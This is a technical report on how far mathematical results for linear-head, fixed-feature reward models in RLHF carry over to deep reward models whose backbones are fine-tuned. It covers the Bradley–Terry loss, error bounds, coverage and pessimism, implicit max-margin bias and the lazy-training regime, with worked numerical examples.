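# How far linear-model analyses of preference learning carry over to deep reward models

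## Reward models, linear heads and what it means for a result to transfer

A reward model gives a prompt and response together a single score, and is trained to score preferred responses higher. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training chat assistants. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses.

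Much of the mathematical theory of RLHF assumes simpler reward models than those in use. In the theory, a reward is usually a weighted sum of fixed, known features, and only the weights are learned, which makes the problem a form of logistic regression. In practice, a reward model is a language model, sometimes with tens of billions of parameters, and training usually changes the features as well as the weights. A theorem about the linear case may still predict what happens in a deep model, may predict the direction of an effect but not its size, or may fail entirely. Which of these happens depends a good deal on the kind of claim the theorem makes.

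### From choices to a loss

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a labeler preferred and a response y⁻ that the labeler rejected. The labeler can be a language model. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade responses from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, then turned the grades into pairs and discarded the ties.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Every item i has a positive strength p_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form that reward models use. Write each strength as p = e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i). The result is

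P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Training picks the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. That amounts to minimizing, on average over the training pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The slope of this loss with respect to the score difference has size σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)), which is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The next update therefore depends mostly on badly misranked pairs and hardly at all on pairs the model already ranks confidently and correctly.

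The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a raw score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on unseen comparisons (the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher), its calibration and its downstream results. The book also describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, which is true of any reward model, deep or not. But the theorems associated with logistic regression, including the convexity of the loss, require the score to be linear in the trained parameters.

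The Bradley–Terry assumption may not describe human preferences accurately. Any such error would apply to linear and deep reward models alike, so it would not affect whether results carry over from one to the other.

### The backbone and the head

The standard architecture goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which built the reward model from a language model on the grounds that a reward model needs to understand language. The reward started as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the same architecture as replacing the last layer, which turns the model's internal vector into scores for the next word, with one that outputs a single number. According to Lambert, the usual choice today is a small linear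 layer applied to the internal vector at the last token of the response.

So a reward model has two parts. The backbone is the pretrained language model, which turns a prompt and response into a vector of features φ(x,y). The head is the small final layer, a vector of weights w. The score is

r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y).

(A constant term in the head cancels whenever one compares two responses.)

The InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion parameters and about 33,000 training prompts. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The model's pairwise accuracy was 72.4% on the labelers whose judgments it had trained on and 69.6% on others, close to the roughly 73% rate at which labelers agreed with each other. Later models are larger but built and trained in much the same way. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) put a linear predictor on top of a 72-billion-parameter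 model and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss for one pass over the data, since longer schedules did worse.

With this architecture, a developer can train w alone or train w and φ together. If the backbone is frozen, φ(x,y) is a fixed vector for each response, and the model being trained is exactly a logistic model on fixed features. This report calls this a linear-head model. In full fine-tuning, which trains the backbone and the head together, the score is still linear in w for any given φ, but φ changes during training and the loss is no longer jointly convex in the trained parameters.

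Both kinds of training are in current use. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter, while *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained only a head of a few thousand parameters on a frozen backbone. Training the head took about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning, and the largest version of the model scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging responses about images. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) combined the two approaches. It first adapted the backbone on 95,017 preference pairs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA, which trains small added matrices), then froze it and fitted five linear heads. A fixed-feature analysis applies to the second stage, but preference training has already shaped the features.

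Theorists mostly assume that the features are frozen. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take the feature function to be "known and fixed". They acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT can train its features further during reward learning, and say they hold them fixed to keep the theory simple. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, observe that existing theory typically works with linear rewards over fixed features and so leaves out how features are learned. One proposed remedy, in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), is to keep the linear analysis and add an error term for whatever a linear reward over the features cannot express. The error term does not describe how the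 features change when they are trained too, as they are in most practical work.

### Splitting a change in score

How much a fixed-feature analysis leaves out can be written down exactly. Let w₀ and φ₀ be the head and the features of some response before training, and let Δw and Δφ be the amounts by which training changes them. The new score is (w₀ + Δw)·(φ₀ + Δφ). Multiply out, subtract the old score, and

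Δr = Δw·φ₀ + w₀·Δφ + Δw·Δφ.

This decomposition is exact. We call its three parts the head term, the feature term and the interaction term. With a frozen backbone, Δφ is zero and only the head term remains, so a fixed-feature analysis can describe only that term.

Suppose a reward model has two features and its head starts at w₀ = (1, 0). Response A has features (1, 2) and response B has features (2, 1), so A scores 1 and B scores 2, but the labeler preferred A. Full fine-tuning then moves the head to (0.5, 0.5), A's features to (2, 4) and B's to (1, 1).

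| | Score before | Head term | Feature term | Interaction term | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The head term moves both rewards in the right direction, raising A's and lowering B's, but it accounts for only one third of the change in the gap between them. With this change to the head alone, the two responses would be tied, whereas the fully trained model prefers A with probability 88%.

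A third response, C, starts with the same features as A, so no linear head on those features can give the two different scores. Training the backbone can separate them, because inputs with the same last-layer features may still differ at earlier layers. If training moves the features of C to (−1, 2), its score falls from 1 to 0.5, although its head term is +0.5, the same as for A. The fixed-feature account therefore gets even the direction of the change wrong.

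The head term in the split is not a prediction of what a linear-head model would have learned, because its Δw comes from the joint run. Each head update depends on the current features and errors, so the head would have followed a different path if the backbone had stayed frozen. Large changes in φ do not prove that anything important changed either, since training could rotate every feature vector and rotate the head to match, leaving every score the same. If w₀ is zero, the feature term is zero, and the backbone gets no gradient on the first step because that gradient is proportional to w.

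The interaction term is negligible for one small training step because it is the product of two small changes, but it may not be negligible over a whole run. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) gives the first-order version of the split, in which the tangent kernel is the sum of a head part and a backbone part. The tangent kernel measures the similarity between two inputs by the inner product of the network's gradients on them.

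In the lazy regime, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach named and analyzed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), the weights move so little that the network stays close to its first-order approximation around the starting weights. Feature learning is a change in the backbone's representation large enough to affect the model's predictions. Networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). Fine-tuning a pretrained network can be lazy or can involve feature learning. In the simplified networks that Anguita, Locatello and colleagues solved exactly in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the scale of the initial weights helps determine which occurs. The backbone still changes in the lazy regime, and tiny changes to billions of weights can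 add up to a feature term that matters, even while the interaction term stays negligible.

### Four kinds of claim

The linear theory contains several kinds of claims, which require different amounts of agreement between the linear and deep settings, so asking whether the theory as a whole applies to deep reward models is too coarse.

Some claims are error rates, which describe how fast the estimated reward approaches the true one as comparisons accumulate. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, the error shrinks like the square root of d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. For a linear-head model, d is the length of φ. For full fine-tuning, it is unclear what d should be. The parameter count is too large to give a useful bound. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and at most about 1.2 million comparisons, counting 36 pairs per prompt, so d/n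 would be around 5,000. The bound would then guarantee nothing, even though the model predicted choices nearly as well as labelers predict each other's. If the rate carries over, it must be with a smaller, effective d, which someone would still have to identify.

Linear analyses also yield advice about which data to collect, or which loss or regularizer to use. Zhu and colleagues recommend being pessimistic when training a policy on the learned reward, marking down responses of a kind the comparisons barely cover. They also recommend fitting whole rankings directly, since splitting them into pairs, as InstructGPT did, uses the data less efficiently. Such advice can carry over to deep models even when every number behind it changes, as long as the better option stays better. But it can also miss what matters most. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made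 the reward model overfit within a single pass, and that putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch prevented this. If every prompt has the same number of responses, both arrangements have the same total loss and hence the same best-fitting linear model, so a theory of the best fit can't distinguish between them.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a result about how trained reward models rank responses unlike those they were trained on, assuming one-token responses and a frozen backbone. They compare the standard reward model with an implicit one, which has no head and scores a response by how much more likely it is under the trained language model than under the original. The standard model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training pairs ranks correctly.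 The implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on tokens it has not seen, however long it trains.

Predictions about the course of training are the most detailed. For a linear head, Razin and colleagues show that one gradient step on a pair (y⁺, y⁻) changes the score of any other response by

η · g · φ(other)·(φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)),

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. The other response gains if its features resemble those of the preferred response more than those of the rejected one. When the backbone trains too, they note, further terms appear that depend on the network's architecture and are harder to interpret.

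A claim of any of these kinds transfers in direction if the sign of an effect, or the order of two methods, is the same in both settings. It transfers in size if the magnitude also matches. Transfer in direction is enough for advice, but it is of little use for an error rate, because it was already clear without a theorem that more comparisons help.

Razin and colleagues tested their account with every parameter trainable. They wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, trained four small language models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) as both standard and implicit reward models, and then tested them on paraphrases of the responses. The standard models ranked the paraphrases perfectly, while the implicit models got about 2% right. The theorem correctly predicted which type would do better, but the implicit models scored far below the theorem's 50% because they had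 learned to rank the paraphrases backwards. Training the backbone is not the only possible cause of this gap. The theorem assumes single-token responses, but the paraphrases were longer, and the frozen-feature formula for longer responses already allows a paraphrase to lose score when the original gains. Razin and colleagues conclude that the extra terms from training the backbone do not counteract the mechanism they identified. That seems right for the direction of the effect, at least in this small test, but the experiment does not show how large the extra terms were.

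## What is proved for logistic models on fixed features

Theorists know how fast the learned weights of a linear-head model approach the true ones, and that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. The central result is a lemma that Zhu and colleagues proved by adapting an earlier argument about ranking. Going through its short proof shows which steps would fail if the backbone were trained too.

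### The d/n bound

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is w*·φ(x,y), where φ is a known function that outputs a vector of d features. Every feature vector has Euclidean norm at most L, and w* has norm at most B. For comparison i, let uᵢ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. The first response wins with probability σ(w*·uᵢ). The estimate ŵ is the weight vector with norm at most B that makes the n observed choices most likely.

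Leaving out a small regularization term, the lemma is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

average over i of ((ŵ − w*)·uᵢ)² ≤ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n),

where C is a universal constant and γ depends only on L and B. The squared error falls as d/n, so twice as many comparisons halve the bound and twice as many features roughly double it. According to Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, this is the best rate that any estimator can guarantee without further assumptions, although a faster one is possible if most of the true weights are zero.

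The left-hand side is the mean squared error of the predicted score gaps on the training pairs. In matrix form it is (ŵ − w*)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w*), where Σ, the data covariance, is the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ. An error in the weights contributes only to the extent that it changes the predicted gap between the two responses in a training pair. If the two responses in every training pair are equally polite, the estimated weight on politeness can be completely wrong without increasing the mean squared error. So the lemma does not yet bound the error on new responses.

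### Where each assumption enters the proof

The proof starts from the slope of the training loss at the true weights w*. With unlimited data this slope would be zero. With n comparisons it is the average of (pᵢ − zᵢ)uᵢ, where pᵢ is the true probability that the first response wins and zᵢ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. Each pᵢ − zᵢ is label noise with mean zero. This noise affects the weights only through its components in the d directions of feature space, so the squared slope, measured in units set by the data covariance, averages at most d/(4n). The 4 appears because a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4. A concentration inequality then shows that the squared slope is rarely much larger than this bound.

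This step uses both the linear reward and the known features. If the true reward is not linear in φ, no weight vector gives the right probability for every pair, and the errors contain a systematic part that more comparisons do not remove. If the features came from training on the same comparisons, uᵢ would depend on zᵢ, and the noise would no longer have mean zero given the features. Freezing the backbone after that training does not fix this, but fitting the head to fresh comparisons would.

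For a small slope at w* to imply that ŵ is close to w*, the loss must curve upward steeply enough. At any given weights, pair i adds p(1 − p) of curvature in the direction uᵢ, where p is the probability those weights give to one of the two responses (p(1 − p) is the same for both).

| Score gap | Probability that the higher-scored response wins | Curvature p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to match one at gap 0 |
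|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38 |

A pair with an obvious winner gives little information about the size of the reward gap, because distinguishing a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 requires distinguishing a 99.3% preference from a 99.8% one.

Bounded norms enter here. Two feature vectors of length L differ by at most 2L, so no gap can exceed 2LB, and no pair's curvature can fall below

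γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)),

which is p(1 − p) at a gap of 2LB. (The lemma as printed has LB in place of 2LB, but the proof in the appendix gives 2LB.)

The last step combines slope and curvature to bound the distance from w* to ŵ. Along the straight line from w* to ŵ, the slope of the loss increases by at least γ per unit of distance. At ŵ the slope is zero, or negative if ŵ has hit the length limit, so the distance is at most the size of the slope at w* divided by γ. Squaring this bound gives an average error of at most d/(4γ²n). The argument requires the loss to be convex in all the trained parameters, which holds for a linear head but not for a network with a trainable backbone.

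The factor 1/γ² is 16 if every gap is close to zero and about 22,600 if the limits allow gaps of up to 5. Some of this size comes from the proof technique, which treats every pair as if it had the lowest curvature the limits allow. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) reviews how much of the factor is necessary. In the classical limit, where d stays fixed while n grows, γ disappears, and the expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable by about d/(2n). For finite n, the factor depends on the distribution of the features. If they are Gaussian, earlier work had already shown that, given sufficient data, a factor of the cube of the signal strength (the length of w* once the features have been standardized) is enough. If the features are only assumed to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, some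 exponential dependence on the signal strength is unavoidable. It is unclear which case is closer to the last-layer features of a language model.

Chardon and colleagues point out that stronger preferences should also make the direction of w* easier to estimate, even as its length becomes harder to estimate. Only the direction matters for ranking, so a reward model can have good pairwise accuracy and badly wrong score gaps. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) quantify a related benefit in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, which bounds the regret, meaning the true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned model scores highest. With no assumption about how clear preferences are, the bound grows as the cube root of the squared error in the reward. As the best response becomes a clear winner on nearly every prompt, the bound approaches the squared error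 itself. For a squared error of 0.001, the bound would then be of the order of 0.001 instead of 0.1. This part of the analysis holds for any reward estimator, linear or deep, because it concerns only the step from an estimated reward to a choice.

### Coverage and pessimism

To get from the training pairs to new responses, one needs to know how well the comparisons span the feature directions that matter for the responses scored later, which is what theorists mean by coverage. Let v be the difference in features between two new responses. The error in their predicted gap is at most

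√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) × (root-mean-square error on the training pairs).

The first factor is small if many training pairs differ along v and large if few do.

Zhu and colleagues built an example with four responses to show what poor coverage can do. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

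All but one of the n comparisons are between responses 1 and 2. The remaining one is between responses 2 and 3, and the estimated weight on the first feature depends on its label alone. Response 3 is better than response 2, but the labeler prefers response 2 with probability 27%, and the fitted weight on the first feature is then positive. This makes response 1 score higher than response 4, and response 2 higher than response 3, so a policy that chooses by score picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least one point compared with response 4. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 don't correct this, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, even though the average error on the training pairs goes to zero.

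Their remedy is to choose by a pessimistic estimate. Take all the weight vectors that lie within the lemma's error bound of ŵ, and give each response the lowest score that any of them assigns. For a response with features φ this comes to

ŵ·φ − (error bound) × √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

The error bound shrinks as 1/√n. In the example, the coverage factor of response 4 is close to 1, because nearly every comparison varied the second feature, so its penalty vanishes as data accumulate. The coverage factor of response 1 grows as √n, so its penalty never vanishes. (Since the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, Zhu and colleagues suggest subtracting the most common feature vector in the data from all the others before computing the penalty.)

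With high probability, the plausible weight vectors include w*, and then no response's pessimistic score exceeds its true score. The chosen response has a pessimistic score at least as high as the best response's, which is at most two penalties below the best response's true score. The loss from choosing wrongly is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best response. The comparisons need to cover the best response well but can hardly cover the bad ones at all. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no other way of choosing improves on the coverage factor times √(d/n) by more than a constant factor.

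Zhu and colleagues link the failure of the plain estimate to overoptimization, the point at which raising a learned reward further no longer improves the quality it was meant to measure, or even lowers it. That seems a fair reading of the example, where the policy selects exactly the responses whose scores are wrong. But the penalty depends on Σ, which depends on φ. If training changes the backbone, a response that the comparisons covered well under the old features may be poorly covered under the new ones, or the reverse. They acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network and point to rougher substitutes, such as InstructGPT's penalty for moving far from the original policy.

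### Which d applies to a deep model

Yao and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with roughly a billion weights whose last layer outputs 2,048 features. One of their datasets, rm-static, has 76,300 comparisons, so with a frozen backbone, d is 2,048 and d/n is about 0.03. If the true reward is linear in the features, the classical limit predicts a loss about 0.013 above that of the best linear head. This excess is small compared with 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every pair even odds.

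The finite-sample bound is much less reassuring. If every gap is close to zero, the bound of d/(4γ²n) on the squared error is 0.11, or a typical error of a third of a point. If the limits allow gaps of up to 5, the bound is about 150, or a typical error of 12 points, which is more than the 10-point maximum error possible under those limits. Even for the model it describes, the theorem is therefore useful for its rate rather than its numerical guarantee.

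With full fine-tuning, a billion trainable weights give a d/n of about 13,000, and the bound is as uninformative as it was for InstructGPT's reward model. The 76,300 comparisons span at most 76,300 directions in the space of weights, and label noise can affect the fit only in those directions, so 76,300 can replace the billion as d. This tightens the bound, but d/n is still 1, and adding comparisons doesn't lower it until they outnumber the weights.

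When labelers rank several responses and a developer splits each ranking into pairs, n in the corresponding bound from Zhu and colleagues is the number of rankings. For InstructGPT's reward model, n would be about 33,000, although the rankings yield at least six times as many pairs.

The proof contains a better candidate for d, called the effective dimension. The regularization term left out above adds a small number λ to the data covariance in every direction. Let s₁, s₂, … be the variances of the feature differences along the principal directions of Σ. The noise step produces the sum of sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ), which is the effective dimension, and Zhu and colleagues then bound this sum by d. Each direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its variance is well above λ, and almost nothing if its variance is well below λ. Suppose that 50 of the 2,048 directions have variance 1, the rest have variance 0.001,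 and λ is 0.01. The effective dimension is then about 230. Regularization also adds an error proportional to λB², because the comparisons barely constrain the weights in the low-variance directions.

For a model with a billion weights, the same sum could be far smaller than n, and using it as d would then make d/n informative again. Computing the sum requires a fixed feature vector for each response. In the lazy regime, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights can serve as this vector because it hardly changes during training. Outside that regime, the gradient changes as the weights change, so there is no single Σ from which to compute the sum.

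### When the weights can rank every training pair correctly

The limit B on the length of the weights fixes γ and also ensures that a best-fitting head exists. Without the limit, no best fit exists when the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector ranks every training pair correctly. Doubling that vector doubles every gap in the right direction and so lowers the loss, and each further doubling lowers it again. *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (2023) also caps the length. However, a large cap makes γ tiny.

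Separation becomes likely when the number of features is large relative to the number of comparisons, since enough free weights can fit any labels. Cover showed in 1965 that for coin-flip labels, separation switches from likely to unlikely at two comparisons per feature. Strong preferences also make separation likely, because the true weights, or something close to them, then rank nearly every pair the way the labeler did. For Gaussian features, *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) describes a boundary curve in the plane of d/n and signal strength. When n and d are large, separation is almost certain on one side of the curve and almost impossible on the other. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) compares Poisson and logistic regression and notes that, in the logistic case, separation occurs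 even when comparisons far outnumber features if the signal is strong enough.

A head trained on 2,048 frozen features with 76,300 comparisons has about 37 comparisons per feature. If labelers disagree with each other about a quarter of the time, as InstructGPT's did, the head almost certainly cannot rank every training pair correctly. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) observes that separation is nearly certain when a linear model has far more weights than examples. So full fine-tuning of a network with a billion weights can probably drive the training loss toward zero, at least if the network behaves roughly like a linear model in its weights.

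*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, on such data, with a small enough step size and any starting point, the length of the weight vector grows without limit, in proportion to log t after t steps, while its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one in this direction makes the smallest score gap between a preferred and a rejected training response as large as possible. The theorem covers linear scores without a constant term, which suits preference data because constants cancel when two scores are compared. The frozen-backbone theorem of Razin and colleagues, about which new pairs a standard reward model eventually ranks correctly, builds on this result.

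This follows from the shape of the logistic loss. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, which is about e^(−gap) once the gap is large. A pair with a gap of 10 therefore has about 150 times as much effect as a pair with a gap of 15. As the weights grow, the pairs with the smallest gaps increasingly dominate, until they alone determine the direction. The same exponential decay makes the weights grow logarithmically. With one pair, one feature and a step size of 1, the weight reaches about 7 after a thousand steps and only about 14 after a million.

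The distance between the weights' direction and the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t, while the training loss falls as 1/t, so the direction can keep changing long after the loss has become negligible. If the limiting direction misranks even one validation pair, the growing weights push the predicted probability of that wrong ranking toward 1, and the validation loss eventually rises as log t, even if accuracy is still improving.

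Soudry and colleagues found the same pattern in a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the length of its weights roughly doubled. These changes were in the direction the linear analysis predicts, even though every layer was training, but the task was image classification, not preference learning. If reward models behave the same way, a developer who stops training when the validation loss starts to rise may miss out on some pairwise accuracy.

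Their proof covers deep networks only in special cases, for example when only one layer is trained and the network's ReLU units eventually stop switching on and off. *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine learning research should treat simplified theory, cites a 2020 extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights. Lyu and Li also saw margins grow as predicted in small image classifiers. Transformers, however, are not homogeneous in this sense. Soudry and colleagues also point out that a deep network's margin is measured relative to the length of all its weights together, which is not generally enough to determine what function the network ends up computing.

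The limit is harder to apply to reward models because of how they are usually trained. Developers mostly use Adam or a similar optimizer, and Soudry and colleagues show a simple dataset on which Adam does not reach the maximum-margin direction that plain gradient descent does. Reward-model training also tends to be short. Nemotron-Cascade's developers stopped after one pass over the data, which is very early for a process that converges as 1/log t.

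### Rewards that are not linear in the features

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, drop the assumption that the reward is linear but keep the features fixed. In their setting a known embedding turns each prompt and response into d numbers, the true reward can be any sufficiently smooth function of those numbers, and a ReLU network on top of the embedding learns it with the Bradley–Terry loss. Apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the network's depth, the error in the predicted preference probabilities, measured by a truncated Kullback–Leibler divergence, falls as

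n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)).

Here β is the smoothness of the true reward, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how rare lopsided pairs are. The share of pairs in which one response wins with probability below t must shrink at least as fast as t^α.

In the linear bound d multiplies the error, but here it appears in the exponent, which is far worse. With 2,048 features, β = 2 and α = 1, the most favorable value, the exponent is −1/513. At 76,300 comparisons, n^(−1/513) is still 0.98, and halving it would take about 10^154 times as many comparisons. For the error to fall even as fast as 1/√n, the true reward would need about a thousand derivatives. The result proves that a network on a fixed embedding converges to the true preference probabilities, and so to the true reward up to a constant, but it does not explain why reward models learn from tens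 of thousands of comparisons. Luo and colleagues obtain a similar rate for deep networks, also with the input dimension in the exponent.

Sun and colleagues' theorem uses the full dimension of the embedding. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a low-dimensional surface. If a dimension of 10 could replace 2,048 in the theorem, the exponent would be −4/14, and ten times as much data would roughly halve the error. The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the global minimum of the loss over a class of sparse networks with bounded weights, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

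One-sided pairs are also a problem when the reward is nonlinear. Sun and colleagues convert an error in the preference probability p into an error in score gap by dividing by p(1 − p), the same curvature as in the linear proof. Dividing by this factor magnifies the error when p is close to 0 or 1, which is why they suggest comparing responses of similar quality.

Of these results, the one that comes closest to full fine-tuning is in an appendix of Zhu and colleagues. There the reward can be any smooth function of its trainable weights, including those of a backbone. The gradient of the score at the true weights replaces φ in the data covariance, and the bound on the squared error becomes, up to a constant,

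(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + (α₂/γ + α₁α₂B) · B²,

where α₁ is a limit on the length of the gradient and α₂ a limit on the second derivative of the score with respect to the weights. (This α₂ has nothing to do with the α of Sun and colleagues.) For a linear reward α₂ is zero and the original bound returns. For any other reward the second term remains however many comparisons there are, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether one can remove it. They do show that with unlimited data the true weights still minimize the loss, so the leftover term may reflect the method of proof more than any real obstacle to learning. What the bound does establish is that the linear rate holds approximately if the score is close enough to linear in the weights over the whole region that training might reach.

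## When a network provably trains like a linear model

In the lazy regime, the score stays nearly linear in the weights, as Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards requires. Theorists know a good deal about when a network enters and leaves this regime. The features in the resulting linear model are the score's gradients with respect to the weights, which usually contain much more than the last-layer features of a linear-head model.

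### Logistic regression on gradients

Put all the trainable weights of a reward model, backbone and head together, into one long vector θ, and let θ₀ be its value before training. While the weights stay close to θ₀, the score is approximately

r(x,y; θ) ≈ r(x,y; θ₀) + ψ(x,y)·(θ − θ₀),

where ψ(x,y) is the gradient of the score at θ₀. It has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the score changes with that weight. The gradient depends on the prompt and response in a complicated way, but it stays the same during training. The approximate model is therefore linear in everything that training changes, and ψ takes the place of the fixed features φ.

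For training pair i, let uᵢ be the gradient for the preferred response minus the gradient for the rejected one, and let cᵢ be the score gap before training. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes

−log σ( cᵢ + uᵢ·(θ − θ₀) ),

which is the loss of a logistic regression on differences of gradients. The constant cᵢ is known in advance, so it affects neither the convexity of the loss nor the argument about label noise. The d/n bound then applies, and because each response again has a fixed feature vector, the effective dimension can replace d.

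The bound also requires the true reward to be linear in the features. A large network meets this requirement on any finite set of responses whose gradients are linearly independent, which is possible when the weights outnumber the responses. Some change in the weights then reproduces any rewards on that set exactly. The shortest such change has length √(hᵀK⁻¹h), where K is the matrix of inner products between the gradients and h is the vector of true rewards minus starting scores. This length replaces B, the limit on the length of the true weights. A reward that fits the starting gradients poorly is still linear in them, but it needs a long weight vector, which makes the error bounds larger.

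### The head part and the backbone part

The entries of K are values of the tangent kernel. For a score r = w·φ, the gradient with respect to the head is φ itself. The gradient with respect to the backbone is Jᵀw₀, where J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the backbone weights. Marking the second of two responses with a prime,

tangent kernel = φ·φ′ + w₀ᵀJJ′ᵀw₀.

The first term comes from the head and the second from the backbone. A small gradient step on a training pair (y⁺, y⁻) changes the score of any other response in proportion to that response's kernel value with y⁺ minus its kernel value with y⁻. This is the frozen-backbone formula of Razin and colleagues with the full tangent kernel in place of φ·φ′. In the lazy regime, the kernel stays the same at every step, so it determines what the network learns.

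The backbone part can distinguish responses that have the same last-layer features, such as A and C in the first section's example. So even a lazy network can learn preferences that no linear head on the same backbone can express.

The backbone part is quadratic in the initial head weights w₀, so it vanishes if the head starts at zero. The linear-head model is then the exact first-order theory of full fine-tuning. It is not exact if the head starts at random values, or if a developer first fits the head on frozen features and then unfreezes the backbone, since w₀ is then the fitted head.

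The backbone can contribute most of the kernel. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (Bae and Lee, 2025) defines the kernel of a very wide ReLU network by a recursion. This recursion implies that every layer below the head contributes equally to the kernel value of an input with itself. In a 30-layer network, the head then contributes only about 3% to 6% of that value, depending on how its starting weights are scaled. This calculation assumes random weights, and the shares may differ in a pretrained transformer.

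### A reward model with two weights

The smallest model with both parts is r = w·v·x, where w is the head and the backbone computes the single feature v·x. Its predictions depend only on the slope wv. Suppose training has to raise the slope by 1. If both weights have the same learning rate and the steps are small, w² − v² stays constant during training, which determines the final values of both weights. The change in slope then divides into the three terms from the first section as follows.

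| Starting w | Starting v | Head term | Feature term | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.172 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.819 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0998 | 0 | 0.900 |

The first-order expansion leaves out the interaction term. Starting from w = v = 10, each weight rises by only 0.05, and the expansion misses about 0.25% of the change. Starting from w = v = 0.1, each weight grows tenfold, and the expansion misses about 82%. The tangent kernel, (v² + w²)xx′, grows by 1% during training in the first case and about a hundredfold in the second.

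The model that starts at w = v = 10 is lazy, but a frozen backbone describes it poorly because half of the change comes from the feature term. When the head starts at zero, the linear-head model is the correct first-order theory, but it accounts for nearly all of the change at v = 10 and only a tenth of it at v = 0.1. A zero head therefore determines which linear theory applies but does not ensure that any linear theory is accurate.

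### Scale, width and the starting score

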